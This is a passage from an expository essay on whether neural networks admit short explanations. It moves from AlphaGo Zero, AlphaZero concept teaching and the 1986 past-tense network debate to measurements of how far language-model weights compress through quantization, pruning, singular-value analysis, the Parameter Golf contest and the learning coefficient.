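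This approach does give practical control. Silver and colleagues changed the network architecture while keeping the training games fixed, which raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Merging two networks into one added around 600 more. Nobody needed to know what any neuron represented to run these tests or use the results. The training loop also explains in general terms why the program improves. Search finds better moves than the network does, and the network then learns to imitate the search.

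But the designers could not tell from the loop what the program would learn. It surprised them by learning ladders only late in training, though human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early. It also came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. They discovered both by looking at its games. The learning rule also doesn't show which move the finished player will choose in a new position, or whether it consistently misjudges some type of position. The answers depend on the particular weights, so they could differ if the same code were run with another seed.

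So the proposal is a good way to understand a method of producing Go players, but it leaves the individual player about as obscure as before. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone might eventually find an intermediate language in which a programmer could write a strong Go player without training it. Writing one this way would be a demanding test of an explanation, and no one has yet done it for Go.

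### Whether understanding is compression

Chaitin has long held that comprehension is compression. He treats a scientific theory as a program for computing observations, and says it explains them only if it is shorter than they are, because a theory as long as the data merely repeats it. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero's short training code would be an excellent theory of its weights. Yet Lillicrap and Kording, who consider compactness necessary for understanding, say that neither they nor anyone they know understands how such networks choose a move.

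The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) avoids this result by defining understanding as compressing information about something in a way that makes it mentally useful. A person needs a compact core of knowledge and the ability to generate from it whatever information the situation calls for. The training code is compact, but no one can work out a Go move from it in their head, so having the code is not enough for understanding.

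The account depends heavily on the added condition, which suggests that shortness alone was never sufficient. Wilkenfeld's earlier papers emphasize other criteria. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) treats understanding as the ability to manipulate a mental representation suitably, and *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) argues that accuracy and intelligibility are separate standards for judging it. For example, a beginner's Go book is intelligible but inaccurate as an account of AlphaGo Zero. The recipe is exact, but a player can't learn anything about a position from it.

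Another objection is that a compressed description may hide how a thing's parts depend on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the study of understanding is motivated by a desire to grasp "how things hang together". *Compressing Graphs* tries to accommodate both compression and these connections by treating what a person understands as a compressible network of connected items. On such a view, a somewhat longer account that shows why one Go move supports another would be better than a shorter one that leaves out the connections.

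Length also matters for a social reason. *Why We Care about Understanding*, by Beckmann and a co-author, ties understanding to models that predict well and are compressed enough for people to store, demonstrate and transmit. This suggests testing whether an expert can learn something from the network and then use it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters. They looked for concepts that the network used but human players did not know.

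They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a list of weights, one for each internal value. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rated lower. They then looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored consistently higher, using as few internal values as possible. The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, compares finding meaningful new concepts to finding a needle in a haystack, because there are so many possible internal representations.

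Most directions found this way may not be worth teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it, and kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and favoured concepts that the activity on AlphaZero's games accounted for better.

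The four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally tried puzzles they had not seen. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would choose. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

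The improvement suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from a small number of examples. The evidence is thin, since one or two puzzles can noticeably change a player's score. All four players also received the lesson, with no comparable group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so one cannot tell how much of the improvement came from getting used to this sort of puzzle. The grandmasters learned from positions rather than a stated rule, so even a successful lesson does not show that anyone can write the concept down briefly.

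The experiment also did not measure how much of AlphaZero's play these concepts account for. If much of its skill comes from a very large number of concepts that each contribute little, researchers could extract useful, teachable concepts for years and still be far from a manual that would let someone play as well as the network.

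## The past-tense network of 1986 and the claim that its knowledge cannot be stated as rules

Unlike skill at Go, the English past tense already has a short description. Regular verbs add *-ed*, pronounced as an extra syllable after t or d (*started*), as t after any other voiceless consonant (*looked*), and as d everywhere else (*moved*). A list of irregular verbs such as *go* and *sing* covers the rest. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that learned to form the past tense and, they argued, contained neither the rule nor the list.

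A small child often says *went* correctly, later switches to *goed* or *wented*, and only gradually returns to *went*. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had unconsciously discovered a rule and was applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a mechanism with no rule written into it could go through the same stages.

### How the network forms a past tense

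The network has 460 input units, which represent the sound of a verb's stem, and 460 output units, which represent the sound of its past tense. A separate weight connects each input unit to each output unit, with no layers in between, so there are 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights.

Rumelhart and McClelland recorded the order of sounds in each word by splitting it into overlapping triples. *Came* becomes start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and one unit for each would have required about two billion weights, so they described each sound by four coarse features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the mouth forms it at the front, middle or back. Each unit stands for three features in a row, for example a stop consonant, then a low vowel, then a nasal consonant. A triple of sounds directly switches on 16 units and also most of a set of similar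 units, so what the network learns about one verb carries over to verbs that sound like it.

Each output unit i adds up the weights from all the active input units. If the sum is netᵢ and the unit's threshold is θᵢ, it switches on with probability

P(unit i is on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T)),

where T is a constant that sets how random the units are. A separate, fixed procedure then finds the sounds that best fit the active output units. Training starts with every weight at zero. When an output unit is off but should be on, training raises the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. When the unit is on but should be off, it does the reverse.

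Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then introduced 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained on all 420 for another 190 rounds. As soon as they added the regular verbs, the network began to make mistakes on irregular verbs it had just learned. For about 20 rounds, regularized forms such as *gived* were stronger than correct ones such as *gave*. The correct forms slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

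The final test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had not been trained on. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was the only response above a set strength, and for another 12 it was one of two or three. Six regular verbs, including *jump* and *warm*, got no strong response. The network gave most of the 14 irregular verbs a regular ending, as in *catched* and *digged*, though it also produced *wept* and *clung*. Seven regular verbs received a double ending, as in *dripted*. A few errors were stranger, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail*.

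Children are not reliable either. Rumelhart and McClelland cited a 1958 experiment in which young children gave the regular past tense of made-up verbs only 51 percent of the time. But the two researchers doubted that any person would say *membled*.

### One exception in 64 weights

A much smaller network in the same chapter shows how a network can follow a rule without containing it. It has eight inputs, eight outputs and 64 weights. Every input pattern activates one unit from {1, 2, 3}, one from {4, 5, 6} and one from {7, 8}, which allows 18 patterns. The rule is to copy the pattern but swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

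After training on the exception and one regular pattern, the network handled both fairly well. When Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on all 18 patterns, it began to swap the 7 in the exception too. It relearned the exception over hundreds of rounds by strengthening the connections from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7 and making those to output 8 strongly negative. It also had to adjust other weights so that these changes didn't spoil similar patterns such as 1-5-7.

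No single weight holds the exception, and deleting the exception would disturb the rest of what the network learned. Yet "swap 7 and 8, except in 1-4-7" describes nearly everything the trained network does. The regularity also lets the network fit the patterns, since a network of this size can reliably store at most eight unrelated associations.

Rumelhart and McClelland compared rule-like behaviour to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on each other, and the rule isn't written anywhere in the wax. They still thought rules described speakers fairly closely, and did not conclude that linguists should give them up.

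### Smolensky's subsymbolic thesis

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) turned this into a general thesis about connectionism, the use of such networks to model the mind. Traditional models of thinking were programs that manipulated symbols, each standing for something a person could name, such as a verb or an ending. In the networks Smolensky described, a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. The units stand for features finer than any concept a speaker uses, and they interact through arithmetic. He called this level of description subsymbolic because its elements are parts of what a traditional model would treat as one symbol.

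Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thinking is generally possible only at the level of units and weights. An account in ordinary concepts has to be incomplete, informal or slightly wrong. He exempted cases where people consciously follow instructions, which he thought rules could describe quite precisely. He said he was formulating the hypothesis rather than arguing that it was true.

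Smolensky compared the two levels to quantum and Newtonian mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball extremely well, even though its particles obey quantum mechanics, but they fail for a single electron. His own example was a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if one resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always obeys Ohm's law, as if the law were written inside it. Given contradictory information or too little time, it may violate the law and settle on an answer that satisfies as many constraints as it can. Ohm's law therefore describes the network well under ideal conditions, but explaining what it does otherwise requires the weights and the equations for the units.

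### The replies

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique of the past-tense network. The network receives only the sound of a verb, so it has to treat *ring* and *wring* alike, although their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*. It also cannot tell when a verb comes from a noun. A hockey player who hits someone with a high stick has *high-sticked* them, not *high-stuck* them, because the verb comes from the noun *stick*, and its sound does not show this. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), thought this example counted especially strongly against Smolensky. Pinker and Prince also attributed the network's childlike errors to its training schedule, which jumped from 10 verbs to 420. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that the jump was exaggerated, but thought that children's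 vocabularies do grow abruptly.

These are serious objections to the network as a model of English speakers. They weaken Smolensky's thesis much less, because a network that produces *membled* fits the rules of English worse than a better network would.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, criticized connectionism as a whole. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are. But one can wire a network to represent either thought without the other, so being a network doesn't explain why people who can think one can also think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with the right structure would merely implement a symbolic program, much as a computer's circuits implement a word processor, and that psychologists could then study the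 program without studying the network.

Smolensky answered that patterns of activity do have parts, though only approximately. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, which differs somewhat from the pattern for coffee in a jar or a spilled puddle. A symbol for coffee would be identical in all three cases. On implementation, he denied that any program over concepts accounts for intuition as exactly and completely as a word processor's code accounts for what the word processor does. He accepted that if one did, his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat".

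The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, argued that this position is unstable. If a network contains no operations on structured symbols, they wrote, a symbolic theory can be approximately right only about which outputs follow from which inputs, and its account of why they follow is fantasy. If the symbolic structure does help produce the outputs, the network implements the symbolic theory after all. In the first case, the explanation is behaviourally faithful but doesn't match the network's steps. But physicists don't regard Newton's laws as fantasy, even though those laws also leave out the steps by which quantum particles produce a ball's path.

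### Exact rules and useful rules

Smolensky claimed that no set of rules over concepts describes such a network exactly, but he thought rules could still describe it usefully. Even if a speaker's knowledge consists of a huge mass of connection strengths, he wrote, the science of language should state laws in words as far as possible rather than consist of those numbers. Another commentator, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, thought that the demand for exactness created the whole conflict. He doubted that an exact formal account of the mind exists at any level, and suggested looking instead for the level with the most informative generalizations.

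The past-tense network is strong evidence that rules can usefully predict what a network does. Rumelhart and McClelland's tables list every strong response to the 86 unseen verbs, so one can check how well the *-ed* rule predicts the network's responses, including its mistakes. The form the rule predicts is among the network's strong responses for 71 of the verbs, and is the only one for 57. A second rule, that a verb ending in t or d may stay unchanged, as *hit* does, also accounts for *bid*, *grind* and *wind*, bringing the total to 74. The two rules, which take one sentence each, therefore predict a strong response for 86 percent of the unseen verbs, though not always the only one.

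The same tables show that these rules are not exact. The rules don't predict *membled* or how strongly *sipped* competes with *sepped*. They also misdescribe the mechanism, because the network never checks whether a verb is regular. It handles *go* and *walk* the same way, by adding up weights.

But this is evidence only against the familiar rules of grammar, and a set of rules that nobody has thought of might do better. The network also doesn't show that every exact description must be as long as the weights. Training consisted of 79,900 verb presentations, each of which changed a weight by at most 1. Every weight is therefore a whole number between −79,900 and 79,900, which fits in 18 bits, and the weights and thresholds together take up at most 480 kilobytes. The 420 verbs and their past tenses, written as strings of speech sounds, need only about 3 kilobytes. With a short program and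 a random seed, the whole training recipe would probably fit in 20 kilobytes. Unlike the recipe for a Go player, it would also run quickly, taking about a minute on a modern laptop. The recipe reproduces the network exactly but doesn't explain why the network produces *membled*.

### Later networks and extracted rules

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate, although the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language. Over those years, the best predictor of the past tense of unseen verbs was sometimes a network and sometimes a program that learned explicit rules.

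In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell tried the problem again with an encoder-decoder network, a design then common in machine translation. It reads a stem one sound at a time and produces the past tense in the same way. They reported that it avoided most of the failures Pinker and Prince had listed. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained networks of this kind repeatedly from different random starting points. The networks varied in how closely they matched people's judgments of made-up verbs, and even their combined results fitted those judgments worse than an older rule-based model did. So an exact account of one trained network may be wrong about another with the same design and training data, at least for made-up verbs.

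Other researchers have tried to extract rules directly from trained networks. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that sorts the weights entering a unit into groups of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops the groups that make no difference. The result is a rule such as "switch on if at least three of these five conditions hold". On problems that included recognising stretches of DNA, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. But those networks had an advantage because Towell and Shavlik had built them from hand-written rules before training. The same method could be tried on the past-tense network, but the conditions in the rules would describe things like a low vowel between two consonants. Smolensky could accept such rules without giving up his thesis, since they are not about verbs or endings.

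Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav (2018) extracted a different kind of description from networks that judge whether a string of characters follows some pattern. Their algorithm queries the network about many strings and builds a finite automaton, a small machine with a fixed number of states, meant to give the same answers. It then looks for strings on which the two disagree and uses them to correct the automaton. Some of the networks made no mistakes on their test data, yet the search found strings that they misjudged. The extracted automaton helped to find these errors, which a description of the network by the rule it was trained to follow would have missed.

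## How far the weights of a language model can be compressed

The argument that a complete explanation must be as large as the network assumes that the information a network stores fills most of its weights. This assumption is false for the past-tense network, as its short training recipe shows, but the recipe for a large language model includes too much text to show the same. One can still test the assumption by compressing the model's weights and measuring how small they get before its predictions get worse.

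Llama-3-8B, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024, is a good test case because many researchers have tried to shrink it. It has 8.03 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16.06 gigabytes in total.

### Lossless coding

Each weight is in a format called bfloat16, which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and seven give the digits after the leading 1, called the mantissa:

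weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa.

*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information the signs, exponents and mantissas of the weights carry in several language models. The signs and mantissas are almost as unpredictable as coin flips. The exponents are much more regular, since only about 40 of the 256 possible values occur and a few of those account for most weights. An ideal code would need about 2.6 bits per exponent instead of 8.

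The DFloat11 format compresses the exponents of the weights with Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. If four exponents occurred with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 would take 1.75 bits on average rather than 2. DFloat11 shrinks Llama-3-8B to 11.26 gigabytes, or 11.2 bits per weight, and decompression restores the original weights exactly. A model with 405 billion weights shrinks by about the same proportion, from 812 to 551 gigabytes.

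DFloat11 shrinks the weights by a factor of only 1.4. But it codes them one at a time, so it would miss any pattern that spans several weights, just as it would miss the rule behind the digits of π. It also has to preserve every digit of the mantissa, even those too small to noticeably affect the output.

### Rounding to 4, 3 and 2 bits

Quantization drops those digits by replacing each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. A typical program takes 128 neighbouring weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and divides the range between them into equal steps. Using 4 bits per weight gives 16 allowed values. If they start at −0.08 and are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. The file records that this is the twelfth value, and stores the step size once for the whole group.

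Rounding errors grow quickly as the number of bits falls. If the weights in a group follow a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors is about 1 percent of the sum of the squared weights at 4 bits, 5 percent at 3 bits and over 25 percent at 2 bits.

GPTQ, a method from 2022, limits the damage by rounding a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the remaining ones so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. In 2024 Wei Huang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B and measured how well the rounded model predicted Wikipedia articles. The table converts their results to nats per token. The file sizes account for the two matrices, with 1.05 billion weights in total, that translate between tokens and the network's internal values. GPTQ normally leaves these matrices at 16 bits.

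| Form of Llama-3-8B | File size | Times smaller | Added loss in nats | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Lossless coding | 11.3 GB | 1.4 | 0 | 16% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.7 GB | 2.8 | 0.06 | 15% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 4.8 GB | 3.3 | 0.30 | 12% |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 4.0 GB | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.5% |

The collapse at 2 bits is partly due to GPTQ. Albert Tseng and colleagues showed in 2024 that rounding eight weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list of eight-number patterns works much better than rounding each weight alone. At 2 bits per weight, this added only about 0.2 nats to the loss of Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion weights.

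Compression that reduces a model's average performance only slightly may reduce it more on particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected examples in which even 8-bit rounding noticeably reduced performance. In blind comparisons by users, the 405-billion-weight Llama scored 1,293 on coding questions and its 8-bit version scored 1,277, which means the original would win about 52 percent of the time. A small reasoning model's score on a set of hard problems fell from 48.8 to 44.3 percent, but the researchers had also rounded some of the values this model computes while running, so rounding the weights may not account for the whole drop.

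### Training at low precision

The cost of rounding also depends on how long a model has trained. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2025), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained more than 465 models of up to 1.7 billion weights and rounded them afterwards. For a model with N weights that trained on D tokens, rounding to P bits added a loss of roughly

C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c),

where a, b, c and C are positive constants that they fitted to the data. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, and the damage grows with the amount of training text per weight. This is what one would expect if longer training stores more information in the same weights. Llama-3-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, so it should be harder to compress than an equally large model with less training. The same formula also implies that a network's size alone says little about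 how full it is.

A network can also learn to work with rounded weights from the start. During training, the computer keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses a rounded version to compute the output. Rounding has no useful slope, so the training algorithm skips that step when calculating how to adjust the precise copy. In April 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model of 2 billion weights whose main matrices contain only −1, 0 and 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per weight. The model takes up 0.4 gigabytes, not counting the token table, and Microsoft reported scores close to those of good 16-bit models with a similar number of weights.

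At 1.6 bits per weight, 8 billion weights would fit in 1.6 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of Llama-3-8B. But such a model would be a different network with similar abilities, so it would show that those abilities fit in 1.6 gigabytes without showing that Llama-3-8B itself can be described that briefly.

### Pruning and factorization

Pruning sets some weights to zero so that the file does not have to store them. The file must still record which weights remain, which reduces the saving. If half of a model's 4-bit weights are set to zero in no particular pattern, the remaining values take an average of 2 bits per original weight, and recording their positions takes 1 more bit. The total of 3 bits per weight is the same as if every weight had been rounded to 3 bits.

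In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally introduced Deep Compression, which combines pruning, quantization and Huffman coding. They shrank AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, from 240 to 6.9 megabytes without loss of accuracy. This is a factor of 35, or about half that if the original weights are counted at 16 bits each instead of the 32 that AlexNet used. Three years later Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that some small image networks contain "winning tickets", subnetworks with at most 10 to 20 percent of the weights. These subnetworks did as well as the whole network when they were reset to their original starting values and trained alone.

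Language models have proved harder to prune. In 2023 Mingjie Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the first 7-billion-weight LLaMA. Deleting the smallest weights added 1.1 nats to the loss. A better rule multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products, but this still added about 0.25 nats. On these figures, rounding weights to a quarter of their original number of bits does less harm than deleting half of them.

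Low-rank factorization looks for patterns across a whole matrix of weights. Any matrix W is a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each part detects one pattern v in the input and adds one pattern u to the output. The strengths σ, listed from largest to smallest, are the matrix's singular values. Keeping only the first r parts gives the best approximation that r parts can give. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, each part takes 8,192 numbers, so the file only gets smaller if r is less than 2,048.

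Keeping only the largest singular values of a weight matrix doesn't compress it well, because too many of them are large. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) found that the 1,535 largest singular values in a typical query matrix of Llama-3-8B account for 90 percent of its squared size. (Query matrices help determine which earlier words the model draws on.) Storing those singular values and their vectors takes three quarters as many numbers as the full matrix and leaves a squared error of 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent for rounding the weights to 4 bits.

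### Parameter Golf

All these methods start from a finished network. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI instead held a contest to see how well any language model could predict text if it had to fit in a small file. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the weights and training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of Llama-3-8B, and training could last at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. More than 1,000 people took part.

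The entries competed on bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Blind guessing scores 8. OpenAI's starting model had nine layers and scored 1.2244. The best entry within the deadline scored 1.058 and a later one that OpenAI accepted 1.057, according to Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*. The computing company Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* gives the winning score more precisely as 1.0565. A gigabyte of text would compress to 153 megabytes with the starting model and 132 with the winner.

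The improvement came from several changes, none of which accounted for most of it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar attribute 0.032 of it to scoring each token with more of the preceding text as context, which required no change to the model. Rounding weights to 6 bits rather than 8 made room for two more layers. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens raised the average token length from 2.4 to 3.7 bytes. A blog post also titled *Parameter Golf* describes the final model, which runs three of its 11 layers three times each, for a total of 17 steps of computation. The model uses GPTQ to round its weights to 6 or 7 bits and includes a 30-kilobyte correction for the remaining rounding errors.

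The best models also kept learning during the test. They predicted a stretch of text, were scored on it, and only then trained on it. This is legitimate as compression, because someone decoding the text would already have the earlier stretches and could repeat the training. But the 16 megabytes do not contain everything the model used by the end.

The two accounts differ on n-grams, which are counts of which token tends to follow the last few. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that, among 429 strong entries, those using one n-gram method scored 0.080 better on average, the largest advantage of any technique. According to the blog post, the best n-gram scores came from mistakes. One program used the token it was supposed to predict, and another assigned probabilities that added up to more than 1. Only 61 of the 1,430 scores in the statistical study came from OpenAI's verified leaderboard, so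 invalid entries may well account for part of that advantage.

The study also suggests that about 6 bits per weight used the space best. Models with one or two bits per weight could have held many more weights, but they did worse on average. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and ten minutes of training might have been too short for a larger network to make use of its extra weights.

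The contest sets a benchmark for short explanations. A 16-megabyte manual of English would have to beat the winners' score of 1.0565 bits per byte, which is a loss of about 2.9 nats per token for tokens of four bytes. Longer training would probably lower that score. A good score doesn't imply broad ability. For example, in samples from the blog post, neither the starting model nor one close to the record could multiply 15 by 13.

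### Learned weights and random ones

Any trace of the random starting weights left in a trained network has no structure, even though a short seed can reproduce it. The seed of a published model may be lost, but researchers can still test whether the model's weight matrices resemble random ones.

The test relies on a result that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, m no greater than n, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values ν then almost all lie between

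ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m),

and their density between these limits is

P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π s² m ν).

For example, a random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have standard deviation s = 0.02 has singular values from about 0.64 to 1.92. If a trained matrix with the same shape and standard deviation has a singular value of 5, that value almost certainly came from training.

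Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared matrices from the language models Bert, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with this law. The query matrices had many singular values above the upper limit, while those of the attention-output matrices, which combine what the model has gathered from earlier words, mostly stayed within the limits. They also found that the input patterns v belonging to singular values outside the limits usually matched the main patterns in each layer's actual inputs, whereas patterns from within the limits matched poorly.

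Training may have changed a matrix even if its singular values look random, because rotating the inputs of a random matrix can change every weight without changing any singular value. The check on the input patterns helps rule out such a rotation, but it only covers the patterns that dominate the activity.

Dewage and colleagues tested language models after deleting parts of their weight matrices. In Mistral-7B, a model similar to Llama-3-8B, they set to zero all 112,458 singular values that they classed as too large to be random. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 63 to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In Llama-2-7B, deleting 186,273 of the values classed as random lowered the score from 46 to 33 percent. In Llama-3-8B, deleting only 7,013 such values, all from the matrices that carry content between words,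 lowered the score from 66 to 25 percent.

These experiments show that much of the supposedly random part matters, but they are less reliable as a measure of how much is random, because the cutoff between random and learned singular values appears to be too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise from the median squared singular value, which amounts to assuming that the median lies halfway between the squared lower and upper limits for random singular values. In a random square matrix, it is only about a sixth of the squared upper limit. With the usual formula for the limit, their rule would class about 31 percent of the singular values of a purely random square matrix as learned, compared with the 37 percent it finds in Llama-3-8B's query matrices. The low cutoff probably also explains why they find a great deal of structure in attention-output matrices, where Staats and colleagues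 found little.

### When deleting small singular values helps

If small singular values were only noise, deleting them should do no harm and might even help. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that it helped GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, answer questions such as what a certain person's native language is. Their method, LASER, deleted most of the small singular values from one matrix in a late layer and raised the share of correct answers from 13.3 to 24.1 percent without further training.

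Many of the questions that the model got right only after the deletion concerned facts rare in its training data. It had previously answered them mostly with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the matrix with only its small singular values, the model produced either such words or a wrong answer of the right kind. The deleted part therefore interfered with facts that the model had learned weakly, and was not random noise. The deletion also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss by up to 0.04 nats, so the deleted part had been somewhat useful.

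Staats and colleagues fine-tuned a Bert model, training it further to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values after fine-tuning sharply lowered the model's accuracy, while deleting them beforehand made little difference to the final accuracy. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning works largely through these small values, which would explain why such values can be safely deleted from models that are tested without fine-tuning. In matrices that are not square, training can push a singular value below the lower limit of the Marchenko–Pastur law, in which case the small value may mean that the network has learned to ignore something.

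A network can depend even on weights that training never changed. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a small image classifier at their random starting values and trained the rest. It classified 46 percent of images correctly, compared with 53.5 percent when all layers were trained. They then deleted small singular values from those two layers until 80 percent of the total was gone. The network with frozen layers then did no better than guessing, while the fully trained one still got about 50 percent right. The frozen layers contain 90 percent of the network's weights, and the later layers had learned to rely on their details. A few lines of code and a random seed could regenerate all the frozen weights, so they add almost nothing to the length of the network's shortest description.

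### Fine-tuning and intrinsic dimension

A fine-tuned model usually differs only slightly from the one it started from. *BitDelta* (2024) describes how to store the difference with one bit per weight. For each matrix, the method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, keeps only the sign of each difference, and multiplies the signs by a single number. This number starts as the average size of the differences, and a short round of training adjusts it so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned one. On tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, the compressed model scored within one or two points of the fine-tuned model.

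For a model the size of Llama-3-8B, storing only the sign of each weight's change in post-training, plus a common number for the size of the changes, would take about 1 gigabyte instead of 16. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that performance can drop sharply if the common number is slightly wrong, and that it improves with more than one bit per weight.

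Experiments on intrinsic dimension suggest that some differences are far smaller. Instead of adjusting all D weights, the researcher trains only a short list z of d numbers and computes the weights as

w = w₀ + Mz,

where w₀ is the starting point and M is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. The smallest d that reaches 90 percent of normal performance is the intrinsic dimension. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a network with 199,210 weights to read handwritten digits and needed only 750 adjustable numbers. Since a seed can generate both w₀ and M, 3 kilobytes and a short program describe all the weights.

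In a later experiment, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting only 200 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, was enough to reach 90 percent of normal performance. But about two thirds of the sentence pairs in this test do mean the same thing, so always answering yes gets fairly close to that level. The 200 numbers also describe only what fine-tuning added to a model already trained on English text, so they don't show that the original model has a short description.

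### The learning coefficient

The methods so far give upper limits on description length, which a better method might lower. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for a theoretical measure of how compressible a network is. They used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

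If large changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, a coarse description of the weights will do. Let V(ε) be the volume of all settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant, k is a whole number, and λ is the learning coefficient. Picking out a region of this size takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so a smaller λ means a shorter description.

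Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss may rise by at most ε. If the loss rises by x² + y², the acceptable settings form a disc of area πε, and λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If it rises by x² alone, y can take any value, so the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. In general, λ is half the number of weights when every weight matters independently, and smaller when some are redundant. At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, the leading term is about 3.3 bits per weight when every weight matters independently, and would be 0.33 bits if λ were ten times smaller.

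Urdshals and colleagues proved that a code exists whose length grows with the learning coefficient in this way, assuming the network can match the true distribution of the data exactly. They estimated the coefficient for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights by making many small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rose. They also measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss increased by 0.5 nats. Over much of training, the two measures rose together almost linearly (R² = 0.98). Later in training, the models had higher coefficients and needed finer rounding, which agrees with the scaling laws for precision.

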